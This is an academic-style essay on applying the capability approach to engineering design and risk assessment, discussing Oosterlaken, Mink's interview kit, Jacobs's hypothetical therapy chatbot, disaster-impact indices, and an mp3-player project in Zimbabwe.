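The malaria test is a device for rural areas of developing countries, an example inspired by a real Delft project. The top two layers are related as part to whole, because being free of malaria is part of being healthy. The norm comes from a conversion factor, the low level of education of local health workers, because a test they can't operate won't help their patients. The designer then has to define "clear", for example by requiring that nine out of ten health workers read the result correctly after an hour's training.

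In the walker example, the more concrete capability, moving around, is a means to the higher one, affiliation, because an older person who can move around can meet people. A designer who has affiliation in mind will want the user to be able to stop in the street and talk. Talking while standing is tiring, so the walker needs a comfortable seat. If the designer treats moving around as the end in itself, low weight and good brakes may matter more, and the seat may look like a luxury. This is the better of the two examples because it shows how the designer's choice of ultimate aim changes the product.

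The lower layers do not follow logically from the higher ones. Animal welfare, for example, does not imply an area of 1,100 square centimetres, so someone has to judge whether that is enough. Van de Poel claims that the hierarchy makes such judgements explicit so that other people can challenge them, although the hierarchy does not determine whose judgement is right.

The hierarchy has another limit, which matters more for capabilities than for hen welfare. Engineers work down from values to design requirements, but a product that meets the requirements may still fail to promote the values. For example, the device meets its requirement if a health worker can read the test perfectly, but nobody's health improves if there is no medicine to give the patient. Only a study done after the device is introduced can reveal this, and by then the designers have usually moved on to other work.

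Researchers at Delft still work along these lines. In a guide for researchers and teachers published in *Designing for Values*, Kimhur and Janssen (2025) describe four uses of the capability approach in design: evaluating a situation, setting requirements for a solution, making the design process fairer, and giving people from different disciplines a shared agenda. To set requirements, they ask designers to find out what the target group values, then which capabilities it needs for that, and then which conversion factors stand in the way. The resulting requirements may concern much more than the product. A bicycle project, for example, could produce requirements for the road, the traffic rules and public attitudes to disabled cyclists.

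Kimhur used this procedure for migrants in Seoul, who often missed out on social housing because they did not know they were eligible. The team decided to produce an information booklet. Since the migrants differed in their command of the language and knew little about the city's housing system, the booklet had to use everyday words at elementary-school level and explain things that Koreans take for granted. These requirements follow clearly from the obstacles, but whether the migrants' capabilities grew depends on whether more of them then got housing.

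Kimhur and Janssen admit that designers can't always observe expanded capabilities directly, because they lie in an imagined future. They conclude that work with capabilities in design often remains more conceptual than empirical. They would rather designers proceed than solve this problem first. That advice is understandable, but it left the epistemological challenge open sixteen years after the 2009 article.

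### Many people and many capabilities

The second difficulty is aggregation. A product affects many people and may affect several capabilities of each. If these capabilities share no common scale, as Nussbaum holds, a designer cannot add them up and choose the design with the highest total. This rules out many standard engineering methods, such as cost-benefit analysis and combining each option's scores on several criteria.

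Van de Poel proposes one solution for conditions of great poverty and another for richer societies. Where people are very poor, he proposes that designers set a threshold for every relevant capability and look for a design that meets them all. In an invented example, one tricycle lets its rider cover 12 kilometres in an hour and earn 1 dollar a day, while another allows 6 kilometres and 3 dollars. To compare totals, a designer would have to decide how many kilometres a dollar is worth. With thresholds of 5 kilometres and 2 dollars, the designer can choose without deciding this, because only the second tricycle meets both.

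The rule does not determine what to do if neither tricycle reaches both thresholds, or which to choose if both do. Nussbaum's thresholds leave the same gaps in public policy. The gaps may be less serious in design, because a designer who fails to meet a threshold can sometimes invent a solution, whereas an official has to divide the money available.

For richer societies, where basic needs are mostly met, Van de Poel suggests that designers choose a group of users who share an important goal or a view of the good life. The designer then works out which mix of capabilities serves that goal and looks for a product that supports the mix as well as possible, without trying to maximise any single capability. Oosterlaken connects this with "capability innovation", a term that Rafael Ziegler, who writes about social innovation, uses for a new combination of capabilities. Her example is the Ghanaian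 tricycle, because its cooler added a source of income without reducing mobility.

Designers can avoid conflicts between users' ideas of a good life by choosing users who agree with one another, but only for products that other people can leave alone, such as a walking club's boots. A town hall, a railway ticket machine or a government website has to serve people whose ideas of a good life are incompatible. Ingenious design helps when it finds an option that is better for everyone, but when there is no such option, somebody has to decide who loses out.

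### A new name for existing methods?

Designers will find much of Oosterlaken's proposal familiar, and a sceptic could say that it is only a new name for existing methods. Universal design, also called inclusive design, aims at products that people with very different bodies and abilities can use. Participatory design involves future users in the design process. In value sensitive design, engineers consider moral values from the start.

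Oosterlaken concedes much of this. In 2009 she wrote that capability sensitive design was neither completely new nor entirely different from what others were doing, and later that designers regularly consider such things without using the capability approach's vocabulary. The development organisation Practical Action, for instance, chose audio players for a district of Zimbabwe where many people could not read. Oosterlaken regards the overlap as a strength. She thinks the capability approach can bring together the lessons of these movements and add a worked-out account of what design is ultimately for, which they lack.

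Oosterlaken's reply is most convincing for universal design. Capability theorists can learn from the movement's practical solutions, and the movement can use the capability approach to judge whether a design succeeds in giving people in each group the capabilities in question. A ramp that meets every technical standard fails this test if it leads to a door that is too heavy to open from a wheelchair.

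The capability approach helps keep participatory design focused on its purpose. The design scholar Dean Nieusma complained that designers increasingly used participation to make products more usable and neglected the perspectives of marginalised people. Frediani noticed something similar in development work, where participation sometimes served objectives that the organisers had set beforehand. If the discussion starts from what people want to be able to do in their lives, it can cover more than usability. Organisers who have already decided what to do could still hold that discussion and ignore it.

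Capability sensitive design is most closely related to value sensitive design. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the wider family that includes value sensitive design as an approach that proactively integrates moral values into design. Such a method can serve almost any value. The capability approach narrows the choice by specifying which aspects of people's lives matter, but it does not remove the method's weaknesses. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues, in *A robot with human values*, tried value sensitive design on a robot for the agri-food sector. The method broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements but was unclear about how to deal with conflicting values. A designer with ten capabilities that cannot be traded against each other would face the same problem, perhaps more severely.

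Oosterlaken later dropped the term "capability sensitive design". In *Human Capabilities in Design for Values*, the published version of her dissertation chapter, she writes "design for capabilities" instead, because "value sensitive design" names a specific method that Friedman and her colleagues developed. By then others had taken up the original term. *Towards capability sensitive design* (2013) came from work at the software company SAP's research unit in Pretoria. The unit had adopted "design thinking", a set of research tools and activities for innovation, to develop technology suited to local conditions. The paper proposed design thinking as the practical method that capability sensitive design needed.

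This answers the charge that the idea is redundant, since an account of what design is for differs from a technique for involving users, but it doesn't show that designers who know the capability approach make better products than those who don't. In her dissertation, Oosterlaken wrote that, as far as she knew, proposals for the narrow use had not yet led to real-world applications. A few designers had only just begun, including Annemarie Mink, who was re-examining a silk-reeling machine she had designed earlier. Nobody had tested whether Nussbaum's list helps designers think about a project.

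Oosterlaken did not expect many designers to read Sen and Nussbaum, and she thought checklists and other simple tools would appeal to them. But she was uneasy about such tools because of what had happened with sustainability, where software for assessing a product's environmental impact can combine different kinds of damage into a single number, using weights that the programmers chose and that designers may never discuss. She suggested instead a collection of design cases that kept their dilemmas, and exercises to make designers notice such dilemmas in their own work.

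## Design methods built on capabilities and how they fared

In 2013, Oosterlaken knew of no real-world applications of design for capabilities. Researchers have since developed at least three methods for it. Design teams have tried one of them in the field, while the other two exist mainly as worked examples.

### The silk-reeling machine

The method that teams have tried grew out of a product that seemed successful. In 2004 Annemarie Mink, a design student at Delft, began to redesign a machine that women in Deoghar, India, used to reel silk. The machine had replaced the traditional way of reeling the thread on the thigh, but its parts failed and the yarn kept breaking. According to *Developing design to make a difference*, an article in Delft's university newspaper, Delta, a non-governmental organisation asked Mink for a smaller machine that women could use at home. It also had to produce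 more and better yarn and be safe around small children, because the old machine was tall and had uncovered moving wheels.

Mink spent 18 months with potential users and four years on the design. The new machine reached the market in 2008. Mink (2016) reports in *Capability Driven Design* that it was easy to carry and improved the women's income, working conditions and safety.

In 2010 she looked at the project again and found three problems. Around 30 women had worked together in a reeling centre, which most preferred, but they had to work at home now that the machine fitted into a house. Some missed the status the bigger machine had given them. The new machine was also so easy to use that it encouraged child labour, which could keep girls out of school.

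In Deoghar, the portable machine displaced the option of working at the centre, even though the women could have carried it there. The new option therefore did not simply add to their capability sets, much as the mobile phone made it harder to be out of an employer's reach. Neither an income survey nor a usability test would have shown this loss. Whether the women were better off overall depends on how much they earned and how isolated they became, and may differ from one woman to the next.

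To evaluate the project, Mink drew up a list of valuable "beings and doings" in *Design for Well-Being* (2016), using 36 existing lists, including Nussbaum's ten capabilities and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She had already spent 18 months among these women without finding out that they missed their colleagues. She told Delta that she had been "really focused on the product". A good interviewer could have found this out without a list, but Mink, though she had enough time, had nothing that prompted her to ask about the rest of the women's lives.

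### Capability Driven Design

Mink's doctoral research, which she began in 2010, produced Capability Driven Design, a method that makes designers ask questions in the first phase of a project, when they are still trying to understand the people they design for. Manuals for human-centred design already explained how to conduct an interview, but they left the choice of topics to the designer. In *Using the Capability Approach to Detect Design Opportunities*, Mink, van der Marel and colleagues (2015) set out to supply the topics. They merged Nussbaum's list with several others, deleted the duplicates and sorted the rest into thirteen categories: health, nutrition, safety, education, meaningful work, leisure, mobility, partner and family, friends, self-determination, cultural and spiritual life, accommodation, and one for products, plants and animals.

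The full method has four steps. Designers prepare, gain an informal insight into people's lives, gain a deeper insight, and then verify what they have learned and use it. Its main tool is an interview kit called the Opportunity Detection Kit, which works like this:

1. The interviewer explains the purpose, asks for consent and shows photographs of his or her own life to break the ice.
2. The participant maps an ordinary day on a timeline.
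3. The two go through the categories with illustrated question cards. Each category has "ideal" questions, which state what the designer really wants to know, and simpler "sensitizing" questions to start the conversation. The participant can answer by drawing.
4. The participant ranks the categories from very important to not important.

Throughout the interview, the designer listens for the resources a person has and the conversion factors that help or hinder their use. The designer also listens for four aspects of choice, which Mink takes from the development scholar Dorothea Kleine: whether an option exists, whether the person knows about it, whether they use it, and whether it leads to the result they wanted. These distinctions help with Oosterlaken's problem of products that nobody uses. Someone who knows about water filters but doesn't want one needs a different response from someone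 who has never heard of them.

The kit's wording is a weakness because nearly all its category descriptions begin with "feeling", such as the feeling of having enough food or of being able to leave the house whenever one wants. A woman who stopped wanting to go out long ago may feel free to do so even if she isn't. The wording therefore reintroduces the problem of adaptive preferences. The timeline helps somewhat because it records what people do all day as well as how they feel about it.

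### The field tests

After four small pilots in the Netherlands and India, the team tried the kit on the Philips Chulha, a clay cooking stove for rural India. More than a hundred were in use in the south of the country. From February to April 2012 Floris van der Marel, then a master's student, interviewed the stove's developers, manufacturers and users. He began each interview with the stove, went through all the categories and then returned to the stove to see whether people's views of it had changed.

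Before using the questions, he discussed them with his interpreter and a man who installed the stoves, and the team dropped those about affection, choosing a partner, happiness, having children and life expectancy as offensive or taboo. After five trial interviews, the team simplified other questions and split three categories that were too broad.

Relatives or friends were present at eleven of the thirteen interviews in two of the villages. One of the kit's questions is whether people feel involved in family decisions, and a wife may answer differently when her husband is sitting next to her. So the test probably revealed least about relationships within the family, which outsiders most need help understanding.

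Mink and colleagues report that the interviews made participants think harder about the stove's effects and revealed new ways to improve it, along with opportunities for other products. They compared their results with existing evaluations of the stove. They did not have a second team conduct ordinary interviews in the same villages, and they state that they don't aim to prove their kit better than other tools. They asked how users lived before and after getting the stove, which is more than most design studies do, but they asked both questions afterwards, so they had to rely on users' memories.

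Student teams then used the kit to design new products. One team, which included Misja van Sitteren, went to Bangladesh to develop diapers for disabled adolescents. The team hoped mothers could make the diapers at home, but interviews showed that the mothers had no time. Selling them in pharmacies was also a problem, because men did the shopping while women put the diapers on the adolescents, and many of the women could not have read the instructions. Owen Thijssen, who worked on a household water purifier for Bandung in Indonesia, thought the drawings and pictures drew honest opinions from people who might otherwise have told him what they expected he wanted to hear.

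The diaper project is good evidence that asking about daily life can save a team from a bad plan. It is weaker evidence that the capability categories help, since competent market researchers would also find out who does the shopping.

By 2016, eight design teams had used Capability Driven Design in their projects and 52 experts from various countries had assessed it. *Comprehensive user insight to improve technologies for development* (2018) reports that teams said the method quickly showed them people's culture and priorities, helped them make decisions and gave them ideas. These are the teams' impressions. To learn whether the method leads to better products, someone would have to give similar teams the same brief with and without it, and go back to the users a year or two later. Mink's account of the evaluation mentions no such comparison or follow-up. Her own return to Deoghar remains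 the most informative follow-up, but it concerned a machine she had designed before she knew the method.

### Jacobs's therapy chatbot

While Mink wanted to help designers who know too little about their users, the philosopher Naomi Jacobs started from a moral problem. She developed her version of capability sensitive design in a dissertation on health technologies that try to change people's behaviour. Eindhoven University of Technology's *How ‘ethics by design’ could remedy the concerns* (2021) explains that she was particularly concerned about vulnerable users.

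Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, criticizes value sensitive design, which has no moral theory of its own. She argues that designers who use it can therefore present their own values as neutral, or mistake what people happen to value for what they ought to value. She keeps the method's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations and adds Nussbaum's ten capabilities as an explicit starting point. Stakeholders then help select and specify the capabilities that matter for the project.

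Jacobs also asks designers to check the conversion factors of everyone a product is meant for. A soap dispenser in a public toilet is meant for everyone, but one model had an infrared sensor that did not detect dark skin. Women sit further forward in cars than the standard seating position, and run a greater risk of injury in a crash. In such cases Jacobs thinks the designers are largely to blame, even if they never intended to exclude or endanger anyone.

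Jacobs illustrates the procedure with an imaginary chatbot that offers therapy for problems such as depression and anxiety. In the conceptual investigation, the designers select six of Nussbaum's capabilities, including health, affiliation and practical reason. They identify the chatbot's users and others it will affect indirectly, such as psychologists, relatives and insurers. Then they list conversion factors. A user may be too ill to benefit, or unable to put painful feelings into words. Stigma may make it hard to speak openly, and someone in a crowded home may have nowhere private to type.

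In the empirical investigation, designers check these assumptions with the people concerned through interviews, surveys or focus groups. Ideally, they return later with a prototype and ask people whether it suits them.

In the technical investigation, the designers use the hierarchy that Oosterlaken adapted from van de Poel to turn capabilities into requirements. Jacobs starts with the capability of affiliation and derives the norm that a person should be able to have confidential conversations, which leads to the requirement of end-to-end encryption. A second norm, that people should be able to speak about their thoughts and be listened to, leads to daily messages asking how the user is doing and a way to reach a human professional by typing "SOS".

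The daily messages show how a requirement can satisfy a norm and still fail to support the capability. Jacobs worries that people may confide in chatbots and neglect their friends, and a chatbot that starts a conversation every day could make that more likely. Finding out whether it does would require studying users' friendships over time, because tracing a requirement back up the hierarchy cannot answer that question.

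Her discussion of conflicts is more useful to designers. Health seems to require professionals to monitor the conversations so they can step in during a crisis, but encryption prevents this monitoring. Since Nussbaum's capabilities cannot be traded against one another, Jacobs tells designers to look for a feature that serves both capabilities. She suggests a panic button, an emergency contact the user names at the start, or an initial test that sends people with severe problems to a human professional.

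Each of these measures reduces the conflict without removing it. The panic button fails those who are too ill to press it, and the initial test misses people who get worse later. The emergency contact helps only if something detects the danger in messages that nobody else can read. The designers still have to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of confidentiality. Jacobs would have them try the alternatives with stakeholders, which would at least show which failures occur in practice.

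Jacobs did not test any of this on a real chatbot. She compares her method with value sensitive design only by argument, and ends by calling for empirical work on the method's merits and limits. Jacobs and IJsselsteijn (2021), in *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, took a first step by interviewing nine design experts about the method's strengths and weaknesses and whether they could use it. Such interviews can show whether a method appeals to designers, but not how it affects the people who use their products.

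Later work has mostly extended the proposal to new fields. Jacobs and Evers (2023), in *Ethical perspectives on femtech*, recommend it for women's health technology. *Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity* (2025) argues that considering conversion factors can help designers make digital health products that serve people equally.

### Who chooses the values?

Some capability theorists think that starting from Nussbaum's list, as Jacobs does, already gives the expert too much power. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) prefer to build on Sen. They think designers should use a fair procedure through which the people affected choose and rank the values themselves, rather than a ready-made list.

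Cenci and Cawthorne's case is a drone that the humanitarian organisation WeRobotics flew in the Peruvian Amazon, between the city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. It carried medical supplies and blood samples, and could cut the time for a diagnosis from as much as 28 hours to a few hours. The researchers first inferred the organisation's values from its website and the development goals it endorsed. They then redesigned the drone on paper, ranking health first, material welfare and economic efficiency second, and the environment third.

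With this ranking, a combustion engine replaces the electric motors. The drone becomes twice as fast but pollutes more, though still less than the river boat. Local manufacture would bring skilled jobs to the area. The exercise shows that even one organisation's values favour different designs, and that value sensitive design offers no rule for choosing between them.

Neither design takes the villagers' values into account. The drone was a standard American model with small modifications. Residents might have preferred a road or a bridge, and the boat operators stood to lose business. Cenci and Cawthorne imagine a village where 80 per cent of the people depend on the boats for their income. A faster and cheaper drone there could take away most of the village's livelihood.

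Cenci and Cawthorne propose starting a project with workshops in which residents, local businesses, officials and engineers discuss their conflicting values until they agree on a ranking. The engineers can say immediately which wishes are technically realistic. Cenci and Cawthorne expect shared values to emerge "naturally" from these discussions, and claim that this avoids the problem of adding up capabilities that have no common scale.

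That is too optimistic, because patients and boat operators may still disagree after a long and fair discussion, and the people with the fewest capabilities are often the least able to attend or speak up. Jacobs replies that her method leaves enough room for deliberation, because designers can revise the list based on what stakeholders tell them. The two methods would then differ mainly when a group agrees on something that leaves a few members badly off. Nussbaum's thresholds give those members an argument against the majority as well as a hearing, which is all a purely procedural method can offer.

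Cenci and Cawthorne held no such workshop for the drone, so nobody knows what ranking the villagers would have chosen or whether a drone based on it would have served them better. They concede that their approach is much more demanding than applying a fixed list and that it needs teams from several disciplines to work together from the start, which rarely happens.

### Too much time and too much theory?

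All three methods are demanding for designers who may have only a few weeks abroad and no background in philosophy. Van Sitteren and Thijssen found Mink's kit time-consuming. They also told Delta that the kit had changed their preconceptions and how their groups designed the products.

Mink responds that ready-made questions save preparation time and that teams that understand their users early redesign less often. She also warns in her manual that the interviews produce a lot of material, which teams must set aside time to process. Comparing hours and redesigns in teams with and without the kit would show whether it saves more time than it takes.

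Kimhur and Janssen wrote the 2025 guide from Delft partly because the theory is difficult. They had noticed that colleagues found the capability approach intriguing but didn't know where to start. They organised discussions from 2022 onwards, including a two-day workshop with international experts in July 2024, and turned the results into the guide. Part of it answers newcomers' questions, such as whether the approach is too individualistic or expects people to overcome their problems alone.

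The booklet offers options rather than a fixed procedure, and some of them take much less work than Mink's method. In her own work on housing, Kimhur chose financial literacy as one important capability because people need it to make informed decisions about a mortgage. She advises that an evaluation need not cover a comprehensive set of capabilities if one is urgent enough. This makes the approach more manageable but gives up the protection Mink wanted, since a team in Deoghar that looked only at earning a living would have approved the silk machine.

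Cards are another way to let people use the approach without learning the theory. The Dutch researcher Annica Brummel describes a set of 20 cards, based on Nussbaum's capabilities, that her university developed over seven years with a welfare organisation. People rank six of the cards to show what they value, then add tokens for whatever in their surroundings helps or hinders them. Researchers have used the cards in projects on poverty, social housing and access to justice, and Brummel finds that people with low literacy can use them too.

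Designers and design researchers have also applied the approach without adopting any of the three methods. In *The Capability Approach: Theoretical Discussion in Light of a Design Project* (2014), Grande and Fladvad Nielsen of the Norwegian university NTNU drew on a field study of energy solutions for refugees in eastern Ethiopia to discuss the approach's potential in practical design work. In one of the more recent cases in the Delft booklet, Lotte Asveld and Susan van der Veen asked small producers in Colombia, Jamaica and South Africa what they wanted from international trade in plant-based materials. The producers often cared a great deal about looking after their environment and keeping their own land, however small, which a project aimed only at higher prices would have overlooked.

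Only one of the booklet's cases, Janssen's study of a Dutch housing block with a new inner garden, looks closely at how people lived with a finished design. The garden made residents feel safer and brought them closer together, but its locked gate shut out people who lived just outside, some of whom already felt displaced by earlier changes in the area. An assessor who recorded only that the block now had a shared garden would have counted it as a gain for the whole neighbourhood.

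## Assessing infrastructure and development projects by capabilities

Designers use capabilities to decide what to make. Engineers and development organisations can also use them to assess technologies that already exist or that others have planned, such as a power grid that might fail in an earthquake or a project that gives audio players to farmers. Designers can learn much of what they need from good interviews and a list of questions, but comparing two dams or judging whether a district has recovered from a flood usually requires numbers.

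### Risk as a loss of capabilities

In September 2019, Typhoon Faxai cut off power to about 934,000 households and drinking water to 140,000 in Japan's Kanto region. According to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), full restoration in Chiba Prefecture took about two weeks, during which more than half of the affected households could not do everyday things such as cooking, bathing or washing clothes. A monetary estimate of the damage would cover the broken pylons and lost production, but little of this disruption to daily life.

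The philosopher Colleen Murphy and the civil engineer Paolo Gardoni, then both at Texas A&M University, proposed a different way to count such consequences. In *The Role of Society in Engineering Risk Analysis* (2006), they argued that risk analysts usually look too narrowly at a hazard's consequences and miss its broader effects on society. Engineers commonly define a risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and an impact. Murphy and Gardoni keep the scenarios and probabilities but describe the impact as a change in what people are able to do and be, so a risk becomes the probability that people's capabilities will shrink.

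The main alternative to capability-based assessment is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses every consequence in money, often by estimating what people would pay to avoid a risk or what compensation they would demand for bearing it. Murphy and Gardoni (2007), in *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks*, object that people often don't know what risks they run, that nobody has a reliable price for a human life, and that the method doesn't require analysts to consider who bears the risk. They could have added that people with little money can't pay much to avoid a flood, so estimates based on what people would pay make the same flood look less harmful in a poor district.

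### From capabilities to an index

The procedure closely follows the Human Development Index. Gardoni and Murphy (2008), in *Recovery from Natural and Man-Made Disasters as Capabilities Restoration and Enhancement*, describe it for disasters:

1. Choose a small number of capabilities that matter for the purpose, that public action can affect, and that don't duplicate one another. Their examples include being nourished, having shelter, being mobile and interacting with other people.
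2. Find an indicator for each capability, because nobody can measure a capability directly. The number of people left homeless can stand in for the capability to have shelter.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the disaster had no effect on it and 1 means the worst effect anyone could foresee.
4. Average the results, with equal weights.

Gardoni and Murphy ask for indicators that correlate with a capability and have a connection to it that the public can understand. For the capability of interacting with other people, they suggest the number of people a disaster puts out of work. This indicator barely meets their criteria. Many people meet others at work, but the figure leaves out everyone who was already without a job, and neighbours clearing rubble together may see more of each other than before.

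A good indicator can also go out of date. Damage to landlines showed fairly well whether people in a stricken town could call for help until mobile phones spread. The indicator may also have to change during a single recovery. Counting the homeless makes sense in the first week, but a year later that number may be close to zero while many families still live in temporary housing. Gardoni and Murphy would then also count the people who have a permanent home.

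To follow a recovery, they define an index of the population's capabilities at time *t*, written *R*(*t*), and take the impact of the disaster to be

*I*(*t*) = *R*(before) − *R*(*t*).

If the index stood at 0.8 before an earthquake, 0.5 a week later and 0.7 after a year, the impact would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. These figures are invented because the paper gives no numerical example. An official could compare two recovery policies by the values of *R* they are expected to produce. The target need not be 0.8, since a town can use reconstruction to fix problems it had before the earthquake.

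The equal weights are harder to defend. Gardoni and Murphy choose them because capabilities share no common scale, so no amount of money makes up for a lack of health. But an average allows this kind of compensation. If one indicator improves by 0.2 and another worsens by 0.2, the average stays the same. Someone who thinks that capabilities can't be traded against one another therefore has a reason not to average them at all, even with equal weights.

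They also divide the total impact by the size of the population, on the grounds that 3,000 deaths affect El Salvador differently from China. This makes sense for predicting how well a country will cope, but it is hard to reconcile with an approach concerned with each person, because the people who died in the larger country lost just as much.

### Acceptable and tolerable levels

Murphy and Gardoni set two thresholds for deciding whether a risk is low enough: an acceptable level and a lower, tolerable level. Ideally, people's capabilities should not fall below the acceptable level for any length of time after a hazard. In an emergency, they may fall between the two levels if the situation is temporary and reversible, but they should never fall below the tolerable level. In Murphy and Gardoni's example, families should have adequate permanent housing. A temporary shelter is tolerable during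 the emergency phase but not long afterwards, and homelessness is never tolerable.

Suppose there are *n* capabilities, and let *C*ⱼ be the expected value of the indicator for capability *j* in the population after the hazard. Here a higher value means that people are better off. The analyst computes three sums:

- *H* = *C*₁ + … + *C*ₙ, the predicted level of capabilities.
- *A* = the sum of the acceptable levels of the *n* indicators.
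- *T* = the sum of their tolerable levels.

Nobody knows in advance how strong the next flood or earthquake will be, so *H* has a probability distribution. For a hazard of magnitude *M*,

P(*H*) = ∫ P(*H* | *M*) P(*M*) d*M*.

The analyst works out the likely consequences for each magnitude and weights them by how probable that magnitude is. This gives the probabilities that the outcome will be acceptable, P(*H* ≥ *A*); tolerable but not acceptable, P(*T* ≤ *H* < *A*); and intolerable, P(*H* < *T*).

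In an invented example, 70 per cent of floods on a river are minor, 25 per cent are moderate and 5 per cent are severe. The chance of an outcome below the acceptable level is 1 per cent in a minor flood, 20 per cent in a moderate one and 90 per cent in a severe one. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.102, or about 10 per cent per flood. Severe floods are rare but account for nearly half of this chance.

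The sums have the same fault as the average. The table gives made-up values for a town after a flood that destroys many houses and leaves the roads almost untouched.

| | Shelter | Mobility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Tolerable level | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| After the flood | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.43 |

Good roads offset the lost homes in the total, which at 1.43 is above 1.40. The outcome therefore counts as acceptable, even though shelter has fallen below the level that anyone should have to tolerate.

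To address this problem, Murphy and Gardoni offered a second version, which compares each capability with its own thresholds. An outcome is acceptable only if every capability reaches its acceptable level, and it is intolerable if any capability falls below its tolerable level. The flood is intolerable by this test. The second version is better, and it is the only one consistent with Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs between capabilities. However, it does not give officials a single number for ranking the towns that fail.

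Both versions use averages over a population, so a town can pass while some of its residents sleep in the street. Murphy and Gardoni therefore recommend repeating the calculation for different regions, income groups and ethnic groups. The choice of measure also affects who is overlooked. Boda, Scown and Faran assessed the damage from Hurricane Michael using both the capability approach and capital theory, which looks at changes in stocks of assets. The two methods identified different people and places as the worst affected, and capital theory was much more likely to miss the most disadvantaged communities. This could happen because a wealthy owner with a damaged villa may lose more in dollars than a family whose mobile home was destroyed.

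Someone has to choose the thresholds, because neither the mathematics nor the capability approach determines them. Murphy and Gardoni, following Nussbaum, would have each country decide democratically where to set them and whether a 10 per cent chance of falling below them is small enough. Yang and colleagues point out that, in practice, thresholds in this method are usually set subjectively, which can bias the results.

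Later versions focus mainly on prediction. Tabandeh, Gardoni and Murphy (2018), in *A Reliability‐Based Capability Approach*, build probabilistic models that relate each functioning to quantities that are easier to predict. Tabandeh (2018), in *Societal risk and resilience analysis*, links these to models of how damaged infrastructure recovers, so that an analyst can estimate the probability that people's wellbeing will be above or below a desired level as repairs proceed. This is an advance on counting collapsed bridges, although its value still depends on whether the indicators track what people can do.

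### Audio players in Zimbabwe

Most attempts to assess technology by capabilities concern ICT4D, the use of information and communication technology for development in poorer countries. In *The Capability Approach and Innovation/Technology/Design*, Oosterlaken (2012) found 79 publications that seriously combined the capability approach with technology, innovation or design, and most of them dealt with ICT. One reason is that a phone or a computer has many uses, and its owner can choose among them. Another is dissatisfaction with measuring a project's success by how many people had access to a device.

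Oosterlaken wrote the most detailed case study with David Grimshaw and Pim Janssen. It covers a project in which Practical Action and a local partner introduced mp3 players in Mbire, a dry farming district of Zimbabwe, in 2007. Grimshaw had worked on the project's predecessors at Practical Action, and Janssen did fieldwork on the project in 2010 for his master's thesis. The district had no electricity, running water, telephone lines, mobile network or FM radio. Government livestock officers had too little time to train the "animators", local workers who passed advice on to villagers. The players carried recorded lessons, mainly on cattle and health, and people came to call them *kamuchina kemombe*, a machine with knowledge of cattle management.

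The project chose voice over text because about a quarter of the population could not read. The lessons were in the local language and aimed at the least educated farmers. When Practical Action consulted villagers about the device, the villagers asked for a way to listen together. The project added loudspeakers so that a group could sit under a tree and discuss what it heard, as was the custom there.

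Supplying power was more difficult. The project considered solar panels but ended up using rechargeable batteries, which the partner organisation charged from the grid at its head office outside the district and transported by car. The players in Mbire therefore depended on a charger, a car and someone willing to drive it.

Practical Action reported fewer animal deaths, more milk and better harvests in its own evaluations. Janssen's interviews describe effects that such evaluations leave out. One farmer could now pay his children's school fees. Another said that the groups had brought a harmony that did not exist before. A third had been unable to do anything for a dying animal and now could: "I am happy since I am a full farmer now!" The chapter doesn't give the size of the gains in milk or crops, or results for farmers in comparable districts over the same years, so it is difficult to tell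 how much the players contributed.

People did not benefit equally from the player. At group meetings the men sat close to it and did most of the talking afterwards, while some women sat about ten metres away and at times could not hear what the men said. Women sometimes needed their husband's permission to visit the animator and hear a lesson again. People who lived near the animator asked for individual lessons more often than others did. The animators gained most, since they had the player all the time. Some traditional healers lost clients to it.

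Oosterlaken calls ICT projects a "double conversion challenge" because they supply two resources, a device and the information on it, and either can fail to help. Everyone in Mbire might hear a lesson about vaccinating cattle, but some farmers couldn't obtain or afford the vaccine. Villagers also had trouble applying what they had heard until the project added live demonstrations. At the villagers' request, the project also recorded local remedies, without checking scientifically whether they worked. The manager of an African telecentre, a public office with computers and internet access, described the same difficulty among its staff. Everyone had told them that the internet would bring them customers, but they couldn't work out how.

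### Wellbeing against agency

Practical Action originally planned for many villagers to own a player, record their own messages and pass them on by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, whenever two owners met. The office of Zimbabwe's president supported the project but made clear it would hold Practical Action responsible for everything the devices spread, and nobody could have controlled messages passed between owners. The players that reached Mbire had no Bluetooth, and the project disabled their recording function before giving them to the animators. Technical and financial problems also counted against the original plan, and Oosterlaken and her co-authors leave open how much each factor mattered.

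The capability approach values both livelihoods and agency, and here the two conflict. The simpler player probably did more for people's livelihoods because the authorities let it stay, but the other one would have given villagers more agency by letting them decide for themselves what was worth saying.

Dorothea Kleine, whose four aspects of choice Mink built into her interview kit, has a "determinism continuum" that helps describe this difference. It places technologies according to how tightly their design restricts their use. A telecentre is near the open end because visitors can look up almost anything. The player without a recording function is near the closed end, and the Bluetooth version is between the two. Kleine argues that the more a technology's design fixes in advance, the more its users should take part in designing it.

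Oosterlaken and her co-authors argue that a capability theorist should not always prefer the more open-ended technology. A telecentre would have given people no new options in a district without electricity, where many can't read. Neither would a player that could record, if the government had confiscated it after the first political message. They conclude that the actual choice was arguably better for wellbeing and possibly worse for agency, and they don't say which should have taken priority.

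Their caution is reasonable, but Practical Action did not take a capability away from villagers in Mbire, who had no means of spreading recorded messages before 2007. Had it removed a function that people already used to talk about politics, Nussbaum's refusal to trade one central capability for another would have counted strongly against the project, no matter how much it increased milk production.

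Open technologies cause the opposite difficulty, because people can use them for purposes the provider did not intend. Development organisations have set up telecentres to improve health or incomes and found that visitors used them for entertainment. An organisation can respect these choices and miss its targets, or it can restrict what visitors do. As with a product that people ignore, an evaluator would first have to find out whether visitors could have looked up health advice but preferred a film, or whether the advice was useless to them.

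### The Choice Framework

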